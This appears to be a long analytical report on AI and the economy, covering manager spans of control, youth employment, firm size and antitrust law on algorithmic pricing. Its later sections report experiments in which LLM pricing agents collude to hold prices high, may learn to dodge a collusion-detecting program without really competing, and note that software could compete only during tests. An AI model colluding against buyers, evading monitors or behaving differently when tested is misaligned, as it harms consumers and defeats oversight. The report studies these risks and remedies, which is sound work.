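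A regulator would need to link the same applicant's records across employers, with names removed, to detect repeated rejection. Employers with good judgement also reject the same people, so the regulator should compare employers that share a model with similar employers that don't. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, some with the disputed features and some without, so it may already hold much of the data for this comparison.

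Pay records would need to include the offers workers refused, what each worker could see when deciding, and the data the software used to set each offer. Researchers could then check whether two people with the same skills received different offers for the same work, and whether the lower offer went to the one who had accepted low pay before. The records would also need each worker's age, sex and race, held by someone other than the recruiters. Employers often avoid collecting this data because they fear being accused of using it, and the Workday case shows how little anyone can establish without it.

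## Will companies need fewer managers and grow larger?

Managers spend much of their time on problems that their staff cannot solve. If AI solves more of these problems, a company may need fewer managers. It may also grow larger if AI lowers the cost of coordinating many people, which limits a firm's size. But AI can also replace the staff who bring the problems, and it can make buying work from outside cheaper than doing it in-house.

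### How many workers one manager can support

In the economist Luis Garicano's model, a firm is a hierarchy in which hard problems move upward. Workers deal with whatever comes in, and managers handle the exceptions. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version with two layers. Each worker solves a share z of her problems alone and asks the manager about the rest. Each question takes a share h of the manager's time, whether or not he knows the answer. With n workers, the questions take h × n × (1 − z) of his time, so he is fully occupied when

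n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

If h is 0.1 and workers solve 80% of their problems, one manager can support 50 workers. If AI helps them solve 90%, they ask half as many questions, and the manager can support 100. The effect is the same if AI lets the manager answer each question in half the time.

Wider spans of control, meaning more people per manager, also reduce the number of management layers. A company with 4,096 front-line workers, in which every manager supervises eight people, needs four layers of management and 585 managers. If each manager can supervise 16, it needs only three layers and 273 managers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) sets out conditions under which AI flattens a company in this way.

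But AI can also increase the number of questions per worker. In the example with 50 workers, 10 of every 50 problems reach the manager. If AI takes over 25 of the easy ones, the company needs only 25 workers, but they still bring the manager 10 questions, so his span falls from 50 to 25. If AI later solves eight of the ten hard problems too, the remaining 17 workers ask only two questions, and a manager could support 85 such workers.

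*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that as AI improves, each manager first supervises fewer workers, then more, in every way of using AI that it models. In some cases, the number first falls because firms use less skilled workers, who need more help. A company that removes managers too early may therefore have nobody free to deal with exceptions.

AI may also be unable to automate some of a manager's work with each worker. In the model from *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), certain decisions still need a person, so the number of workers one manager can supervise approaches a limit however good the AI becomes. If such decisions take 2% of a manager's time per worker, the limit is 50 workers. Even at the AI-run shop in San Francisco, people reviewed the decision to dismiss a worker.

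Giving feedback may similarly limit how many employees a manager can oversee. *Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, recommends a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee. Managers in Gallup's survey spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for managing. A manager with 48 employees would spend all of that time on half-hour conversations.

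### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs ask what happens to people's jobs and wages when firms can rent AI agents. In their model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve, from 0 to 1. People who know less do routine work, and people who know more become "solvers", who answer others' questions. The AI agents all have the same knowledge, and there are more of them than people could work with. AI that works alone can do either job, while AI that only advises can just answer questions.

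The results also depend on how much the AI knows. Basic AI knows as much as someone who did routine work before AI arrived, and advanced AI as much as someone who was a solver. The table gives the model's solution when knowledge is spread evenly across people and each question takes half of a solver's time. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI 85%, as in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

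| | People who are solvers | Wage of the least knowledgeable | Wage of the most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that works alone | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI that only advises | 19% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI that works alone | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that only advises | 2% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic AI that works alone nearly doubles the share of people in the manager's role, because it takes over routine work and someone has to handle the exceptions. About two thirds of them support AI agents instead of people. The most knowledgeable person used to support 8.5 workers, each of whom left her 0.19 after wages. She now supports only 3.5 AI agents but earns more, because each leaves her 0.575 after rent.

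The least knowledgeable workers lose because the best solvers now help AI instead. These workers' questions go to someone who can solve 53% of problems, down from 76%. If basic AI were somewhat better, these workers would gain, because the solvers who help them would take a smaller share of what they produce.

When an advanced AI can work alone, people who know less than it does can no longer earn a living as solvers, so they return to routine work. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can take their questions to an AI that solves 85% of problems, and the most knowledgeable gain because they can use the same AI for routine work. People in the middle lose. For example, someone who knows exactly as much as the AI used to earn 1.00 and now earns 0.85, the rent for an AI agent.

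In the model, AI that can only advise has no other use, so its rental price falls to zero and the workers it helps keep the whole gain. The most knowledgeable workers do worse than they would with AI that can work alone, because they cannot give it routine work and may have to compete with its advice. Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always higher when AI can work alone. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore raise the lowest wages but reduce total output.

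So in the model, the number of managers a company needs depends on how it uses AI. A company that uses AI as a cheap junior employee needs more people to check the AI's work, while one that uses it as an expert adviser needs fewer. Most companies probably use AI in both ways.

Total wages rise in all these cases, but only because there is more work available than people and AI agents can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so many AI agents that work runs out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed.

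The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale, so someone who solves 30% of problems can never help an AI that solves 80%. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. Suppose the AI fails at 20 problems out of 100, and a person can solve only 30, but those include 10 of the 20 the AI can't solve. She is more useful to the firm than someone who solves 80 problems that the AI can also solve.

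### Team sizes and management layers

American managers' teams have become larger on average, mainly because more managers have very large teams. According to Harter, the average number of people reporting to a manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, while the median stayed at about five or six. Most of the rise came from a two-percentage-point increase in the share of teams with at least 25 people. If one manager in 50 went from six direct reports to 66 and nothing else changed, the average would rise by 1.2 and the median would stay the same.

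AI probably explains little of this increase. Gallup's average team size has risen by nearly 50% since 2013, and roughly two thirds of that rise had happened by 2024. Gallup also didn't measure whether the managers with very large teams used AI. Firms can remove a layer of managers to save money without any new technology, and the remaining managers may do the job less well. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching for junior staff is among the first things to suffer when one manager has 12 reports instead of six.

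Surveys of employees suggest that it is common for companies to cut management layers. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites the consultancy Korn Ferry, which found that about 41% of employees said their companies had done so in the previous year. That figure depends on what employees noticed, and it could include companies that removed only one layer in one department.

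*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* cites better evidence from a study of more than 3,100 listed companies, which found that companies reduced their management layers after they adopted AI. The timing fits the simple version of Garicano's model, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the reductions, because a new chief executive who wants to cut costs might both buy AI and remove managers.

Company announcements are weaker evidence still. In 2025 the head of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told staff to ask whether AI could do a job before requesting a new hire (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025, *AI is the Strategy*). Amazon has talked publicly about having fewer managers. These statements describe what executives intend, and executives have reason to impress investors. It would be far more informative to count managers before and after such changes and compare the results with similar companies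 that made no change.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The evidence on junior jobs is better because researchers have payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP and reports no widespread loss of jobs, but a growing employment gap for young workers. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 19% relative to less exposed ones. The previous year's version of the study put the gap at 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

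A relative fall of 19% could mean that employment in exposed jobs fell by 10% while employment in other jobs grew by 11%, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports that total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% over the period. More recently, employment in exposed occupations as a whole has fallen slightly, by 0.2% in the year to June 2026, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*.

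*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for the same pattern in a US government household survey, with data up to September 2026. It also found a relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs, and also warns that this isn't evidence of a general loss of jobs for the young. In the payroll data, the decline is confined to occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI assists workers. In the household survey, however, the difference between these two kinds of occupation could be due to chance. Whether the difference is real matters for Ide and Talamàs's theory, which predicts that the least knowledgeable do better when AI only advises.

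Trends in job adverts fit the case of basic AI that works alone. *The Capability Transfer* reports that American entry-level postings on the job site Indeed fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. Ide and Talamàs cite an earlier study that found fewer postings for entry-level office jobs and more for executives after ChatGPT's release.

Other causes are also plausible. The European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a slowing economy and a long-standing mismatch between young people's skills and available jobs. Experienced applicants may also be taking junior jobs. In Indeed's data, 30% of applications for entry-level positions came from people with at least ten years' experience. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, describes his payroll results as "Correlations, not causal". A general slowdown is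 less convincing as an explanation of the whole gap between exposed and other occupations, though it could still hit exposed industries hardest.

If AI is the cause, companies may regret the change later. Ide and Talamàs treat each person's knowledge as fixed, but people become experts partly by doing junior work and asking questions. A firm that hires no juniors today saves their wages and can hire experts trained elsewhere. If every firm does this, there will be fewer experts to hire in ten years, when firms may still need people to handle what AI cannot.

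### Why AI could favour a few large firms

The economist Frank Knight asked in 1933 what stops firms from expanding without limit, given how much they could gain from monopoly. A standard answer is that coordination becomes harder as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh argue that many of these difficulties come from human limits. People pass on information slowly and may shirk, so a large firm needs many managers to inform and monitor them. AI agents can share information almost instantly and may have no reason to shirk.

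Data could give large firms a further advantage. When AI agents do a firm's work, they produce records that the firm can use to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. If costs fall by 10% every time a firm's total past output doubles, a firm that has produced eight times as much as its rival will have costs 27% lower, sell more, and pull further ahead. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to keep learning from additional data long after people would have stopped benefiting.

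The same firm may also expand into other industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. In the model, as AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one company and different markets come to need similar ones, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones active in many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that such firms needn't have market power, since a conglomerate that sells coffee, insurance and hotel rooms could face strong competitors in all three.

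The data argument depends on a firm keeping what its agents learn. If the firm rents a general-purpose model, small competitors can rent the same one. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm has access to AI on equal terms, and cite a survey by the investment company Andreessen Horowitz in which 94% of about 100 large American companies used existing general-purpose models and 6% built specialised ones. Large companies can still keep their own sales records private, but the main advantage may go to the companies that supply the models.

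### Why AI could make firms smaller

In 1937 Ronald Coase explained why firms exist. A company could buy all its work from outside, but finding suppliers, negotiating, writing contracts and checking the results cost money, so it employs people when that is cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do these tasks at very low cost, which would change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

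*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI systems to accountants, lawyers or hospitals. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because combining parts from different suppliers was too much trouble. An AI agent can now combine them, so customers have less reason to pay for the parts of the bundle that it can easily assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that knowledge goes out of date faster, so maintaining many skills of its own costs a firm more.

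Whether AI makes firms larger or smaller depends on the full cost of doing a task inside compared with buying it. A hotel's bookkeeping could look like this:

| | Do it inside | Buy it from a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work itself | 100 | 90 |
| Coordination cost | 20 | 40 |
| Total before AI | 120 | 130 |
| Total if AI halves both coordination costs | 110 | 110 |
| Total if AI removes both | 100 | 90 |

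Before AI, the hotel keeps its own bookkeeper. If AI cuts both coordination costs, inside the hotel and with the specialist, by more than half, the hotel buys bookkeeping from the specialist, even though coordinating the work in-house has become cheaper too. If AI cuts only the in-house cost, perhaps because each manager can supervise more people, so the hotel needs fewer managers, the hotel has even more reason to do the work itself.

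When coordination costs nothing in either case, only the cost of the work matters. The hotel then uses the specialist, whose cost is 10 lower, unless the hotel belongs to a chain with enough data to do the work for less than 90. The two forecasts differ largely because Shahidi and colleagues explicitly leave such effects on production costs aside, while Hadfield and Koh put them at the centre of their argument.

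Some costs of buying remain even when negotiation is cheap. If a specialist holds all the hotel's records and moving them would cost 30, the specialist can raise its price by almost 30 before the hotel leaves. *The Headless Firm* predicts that such switching costs will keep parts of many companies together. Agents might also reduce these costs by moving the records, but only if the supplier allows it.

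A firm must also answer for work it has bought. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that the usual comparison leaves out who can explain and defend an output once several companies have contributed to it. If a payroll agent built from three suppliers' parts underpays the hotel's staff, they will complain to the hotel. The hotel may prefer to keep payroll in-house, where it can find the mistake, even if buying it outside is cheaper.

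Cheaper outside services help new firms most, because new firms have no departments of their own. Suppose a new coffee brand would earn 10 a week before overheads, but accounting, purchasing and customer service would cost 15, so nobody starts it. If agents provide the same services for 6, the business becomes worthwhile and existing brands face another competitor. Established brands save on overheads too, but they were already in the market, so their savings add no competition.

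### What to count

Evidence that AI has changed the number or size of firms is still thin. The best-known example of a very small firm is Swan AI, an Israeli start-up with three founders, but its growth target is still a plan. Bohnsack and de Wet describe how it announced in March 2025 that it aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue by using more than 20 AI agents instead of hiring anyone. Its success or failure would be weak evidence of how many other start-ups could do the same.

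Large firms have an early lead in using AI, according to the Census Bureau survey and the AI pricing job adverts described earlier. They may adopt it sooner because they can afford specialists. The lead may not last if small firms can soon rent the same tools.

National statistics on new firms and market shares should be compared with those from earlier years. In the United States, applications to start a business jumped in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so a high number of applications today isn't enough to credit AI. Many American industries had also become more concentrated in the decades before that. A more convincing test would compare industries where agents can do much of the work, such as bookkeeping, with industries where they can't, such as plumbing, and check whether entry and market shares began to diverge after firms adopted agents.

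Researchers would have to measure size by both sales and employment. If Swan AI reached its target, it would have very few employees but $10 million in revenue per founder. An industry full of such firms could look fragmented in employment data even if a few of them made most of the sales.

Even market shares can mislead about competition on price. If a hundred small hotels buy pricing software from the same supplier and all follow its recommendations, one program sets every rate, even though each hotel has a small share of the market. The American landlords who shared pricing software may be a real example. If AI makes firms smaller because they buy more from outside suppliers, the number of those suppliers may affect prices more than the number of firms.

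## Can competition law reach prices that no one agreed on?

In the United States and many other countries, the law bars competing firms from agreeing on prices but allows them to charge high prices that they arrive at separately. Much of the harm described so far could therefore be legal, whether it comes from Q-learners that punish price cuts or from owners who give their managers false cost figures. The hardest cases now before the courts involve rivals that buy the same pricing software. Researchers have proposed new rules for programs that only react to each other's prices, and some of these rules work well in simulations.

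### Why courts look for an agreement

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. If competitors agree on a price, the agreement is illegal whatever its effect. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Section 1 requires an agreement in either case. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*).

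One reason is that a court would not know what to order instead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", because a firm can hardly set prices without considering how its competitors will react.

Collusion can also look like ordinary competition. Two coffee firms that charge 7 could be colluding with a unit cost of 3 or competing with a unit cost of 4.5, and an outsider who does not know the cost cannot tell which. American courts therefore require evidence beyond parallel prices, known as "plus factors", such as signs that firms exchanged private information or acted against their own interests.

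European law also bans dominant firms from abusing their position, even without an agreement. But the European Commission's guidelines of September 2026 concern exclusionary abuse, in which a dominant firm shuts out its rivals. When all sellers charge too much, they harm customers but usually benefit one another.

The case is simple when people agree on prices and software only carries out the deal, as with the two poster sellers on Amazon. It should also be fairly simple when AI agents agree in writing, like the simulated vending businesses that set minimum prices by email. No employee would have agreed to anything, but each company chose its agent, and the emails would be evidence. Firms that buy the same software are harder to judge, because each signs a contract with the supplier, not with its rivals. If two programs only watch each other's prices, there may be no agreement.

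### Two cases about the same hotel software

In American law, a hub-and-spoke conspiracy is one in which competitors coordinate through a company that deals with all of them. That company is the hub, and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. To prove price fixing, plaintiffs must also show an agreement among the competitors, called the rim. Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about hotels that used software from one supplier, Cendyn.

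In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's pricing software. They first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations, but they dropped this claim on appeal. They still argued that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. All the hotels may charge more as a result, but each still wants to win the others' guests.

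In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), guests of Atlantic City casino hotels did allege an agreement. They claimed that the hotels' pricing software recommended rates by combining each hotel's private, up-to-date prices and occupancy with its rivals' data, and that the hotels knew this. According to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026), the appeals court revived the case after a lower court had dismissed it, and several other lower courts had dismissed similar claims.

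| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 15, 2025 | July 29, 2026 |
| Agreement among the hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Alleged |
| Pooling of private data | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Recommended prices accepted | 90%, according to the guests | 90%, according to the guests |
| Result | Case stays dismissed | Case continues |

Neither court had heard evidence. At this stage judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask only whether they could plausibly amount to a violation. The Third Circuit stressed that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software really works, so the guests still have to prove their case.

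The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding power over its prices. A complaint like the one from Atlantic City might therefore have survived in Las Vegas too. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* notes that the Atlantic City ruling is the first appeal decision to directly address what plaintiffs must allege in a hub-and-spoke case about pricing software. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026, three months before the Atlantic City ruling.

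The courts also treated the 90% figure differently. The Ninth Circuit gave it less weight than the fact that no hotel had to accept a recommendation. The Third Circuit thought the figure supported an inference of agreement, partly because hotels allegedly needed special permission to override a rate and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode one. US antitrust agencies have gone further, arguing that a shared algorithm for starting prices can be illegal even if competitors end up charging different prices, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of agreement by itself, though. In a study by Garcia and colleagues, hotel managers copied most recommendations when they changed a price, probably because copying took one click.

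The guests' price data are more suggestive. Between 2017 and 2019, the Atlantic City hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill rooms, because guests gamble. The Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates high as rooms emptied.

There is at least one other possible explanation for higher room rates, based on figures the court cites. Casino revenue fell from about 72% of the industry's total in 2017 to 55% in 2019. If each guest brought in less from gambling, hotels had less reason to sell rooms cheaply, and even hotels that were competing would have raised their rates. The falling share doesn't prove that gambling revenue per guest fell, because other revenue may have grown. A trial could examine spending per guest.

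The Ninth Circuit compared pricing software with market research, but a research firm that only describes customers could not raise prices as a shared developer does in Harrington and Ortner's model. That developer serves every firm and recommends 7.5 in strong coffee markets, where firms with their own software would charge 7, although the firms have agreed on nothing. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. That overstates the ruling's effect, given what the court left open, but plaintiffs who cannot see inside the software may struggle to show that it pools data.

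### Limits on shared data and shared models

The US government's settlement with RealPage, the rental software company, mainly restricts the use of private data. RealPage's software may no longer use rival landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least a year old. The company also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts and to accept an outside monitor.

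*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents its experiments as direct evidence for this approach, but they are only weak evidence about the RealPage settlement. Prices fell when one seller could not see its rival's past prices, which are public in many markets. The settlement leaves public rents visible and restricts private data for all of RealPage's customers. Sharing data can also make firms compete harder, as it does in Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol's model of landlords.

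Since January 2026, a California law has banned using shared pricing software as part of a conspiracy and coercing another firm into adopting the software's prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York passed a stricter law for rented homes in 2025. It bars landlords from knowingly setting rents with software that recommends rents based on data it gathers from several landlords. Neither law does much about firms that each run their own software and react to public prices.

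Authorities could encourage such firms to use different software, but the experiments with mixed markets showed that different language models often keep prices high together. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also found collusion between different models in markets where two firms choose quantities. On their scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.2 in pairs of different models and 3.0 in pairs of the same model.

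Mixed markets also complicate liability. In Lee's experiments, the model that pushed prices up earned the least of the three that colluded. A fine for whoever raises prices first would therefore hit the firm that gained least, while the followers kept their profits.

### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on finding an agreement. Each seller would have to show from its own records that its software has low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. This means that the seller would not have earned much more by replacing one of its prices with another every time the software chose it.

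Two coffee firms that both charge 6 have no regret. If both charge 7, each earns 20 but would have earned 21.1 if it alone had charged 6.25, so both would fail a strict enough audit. They would fail whether the price of 7 came from threats, from rules that follow the rival's price or from a failure to try lower prices.

The audit takes the rival's prices as given, so to pass it, each firm must in effect ignore how its rival will react. Breyer thought a court could hardly order a firm to do that. A human manager would struggle to comply, but a firm can choose software that ignores those reactions. Hartline and colleagues argue that the burden would be small because known learning methods already pass the audit.

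The auditor also needs to know what the firm would have earned at other prices. The original version required software to charge every possible price at least occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and instead assume that the firm would have earned as much at untried prices as the data allow. Suppose a coffee firm charges 7 and sometimes 6, but nothing in between. When its rival charges 7, it sells 7 units at a price of 6, so at 6.25 it would have sold at most 7. The auditor assumes that it would have sold all 7 and earned 22.75. The firm passes only if its regret is low even on that assumption, so firms that experiment more can prove their innocence more easily.

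A bigger problem is that the auditor may not know the firms' costs. If both firms charge 7 and their unit cost is 4.5, neither has any regret. Colluding firms with a true cost of 3 could therefore charge 7 and pass the audit by convincing the auditor that their cost is 4.5. Hartline and colleagues tried the audit on Q-learners that had reached high prices. They found high regret when the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely, but low regret when the auditor also accepted costs far above the true one. In the coffee market, for every 0.3 by which both firms can overstate their cost, they can charge 0.2 more without showing any regret. An authority would therefore need cost records as well as prices.

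Even with exact costs, the audit would miss small price increases. If both owners give their managers the false cost of 3.41, as in the earlier example, each firm has a regret of less than 0.1. An audit strict enough to catch this would probably also fail many honest firms that had misjudged demand. The audit should also cover every seller in a market, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that one seller can lead another to high prices even if the second has no swap regret.

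Authorities could instead read a program's source code or test it in a simulated market. Hartline and colleagues doubt that either would work well. It is hard to predict how a neural network will behave from its code, and a firm could write software that competes only during tests, much as Volkswagen's software cut its cars' emissions during emissions tests. Using records of real sales avoids both problems.

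### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

Online marketplaces decide which offers buyers see, so they can change how much a seller gains from a price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showing that a platform can destabilise collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers.

The details of the rule matter. Suppose a marketplace shows each buyer only the cheaper coffee, or one brand at random if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 7.5, each earns about 15.2 on average, and a firm that slightly undercuts the other earns about twice as much. But the rule also makes a price war more costly, because firms competing to be shown would cut their prices to the cost of 3 and earn nothing.

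These effects nearly cancel out. With the rule, the firms need a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain a price of 7.5, compared with 0.53 without it, so the rule makes collusion slightly easier. Buyers gain a lot if the rule breaks up the collusion, but if the firms keep colluding, buyers are worse off than before because each buyer sees only one brand.

A better rule would also protect the firm that cuts its price. If a firm cut its price to 7 and the marketplace kept showing that firm even after its rival went lower, it would earn 30 per round and have little to fear from a price war. Buyers might then miss the rival's better offer, so the protection would have to end at some point, for example once the rival's price was much lower.

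However, a marketplace might not want the lowest possible price. If its fee is a share of sales revenue, it earns the most when both coffee firms charge 6, so it would have a reason to break up collusion at 7.5 but not to push the price towards 3.

### Telling agents not to collude

Language models can follow instructions in ordinary words, so the simplest remedy is to tell them not to collude. Researchers have tried this in three sets of experiments, two of which also tested penalties. The first two rows of the table give average prices in a market where the competitive price is 1.47. The last row gives the share of runs with severe collusion.

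| | No rule | Instruction or warning | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers | 2.31 | 1.04 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, cautious prompt | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Six pairs of models choosing quantities | 50% | 44% | 6% |

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* is the source of the GPT-5-mini result. A simple instruction to avoid collusion moved the average price from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. At that price, 1.04, each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so owners would have a strong reason to delete the instruction. The study notes that firms may have no incentive to add one and that authorities may be unable to check. It used only five runs per condition.

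Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a ban on collusion in the prompt had no reliable effect. Their agents chose how much of several products to make, and colluded by specializing in different ones. With the ban, Grok-4 Fast colluded less, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, and its average collusion score rose from 2.9 to 3.6. A seller with one product can easily obey a ban by cutting its price, but how to obey is less obvious for a seller with several. A model may even keep to its own product to avoid conflict with its rivals.

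Enforcement worked much better. A separate program watched for signs of collusion, issued warnings and then took 35% to 100% of a firm's profit for the round. It could also suspend a firm from the market. It had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules alone did not stop the agents from colluding.

But the program checked partly for specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. The agents may have learned to avoid what the program detected without competing much harder. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for some of that fall. The prices buyers paid would be a better measure.

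Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning and a penalty in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Warning agents that the market was monitored removed a little over half of the price rise above the competitive level. The penalty, which grew with how far and how long a firm's prices stayed above that level, removed most of the rise. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the penalty formula.

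Garra also added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. The other two then charged about 1.33, below the competitive price of 1.38 for that market, even though the newcomer did not try to undercut them. However, a third seller puts downward pressure on prices even when nobody colludes. All these results come from seven runs per condition with a single model.

Regulators in these simulations impose penalties much faster and with better information than real ones do. Garra's regulator knows the competitive price and deducts the penalty in every round, whereas a court may take years and must first find an agreement. An agent also learns from a penalty only if it appears in the agent's results, so a fine imposed after the company has replaced the agent will not teach it anything. Owners who want to avoid fines could deduct expected fines from the profit figures they show the agent,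 but they have little reason to do so while high prices set independently remain legal.

### The argument against broad rules

A law against high or parallel prices in general would punish firms that are competing normally. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels in the Atlantic City case, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The Third Circuit accepted the warning but replied that the guests had alleged much more than shared software, including pooled private data and confidence that rivals would not undercut the recommended rates.

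Outright bans on pricing software have a similar drawback. Hartline and colleagues object that San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting also prohibits programs that promote competition. Rental software lowered rents during the recession of 2008 to 2010, so a ban could hurt tenants in a downturn even if it helped them when the economy was strong.

Price matching is the hardest practice to regulate because it gives a shop's customers a better deal today but discourages rivals from cutting prices. A ban would stop both effects.

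A regret audit could distinguish competition from tacit collusion. If one coffee firm cuts its price from 7 to 6.25, the other has almost no regret if it matches the cut, but a regret of about 1.8 per round if it stays at 7. If both stay at 7 because each knows the other would match a cut, both have a regret of 1.1. But if their cost has risen to 4.5, they are competing at 7, and they would still fail the audit if the authority believed their cost was 3.
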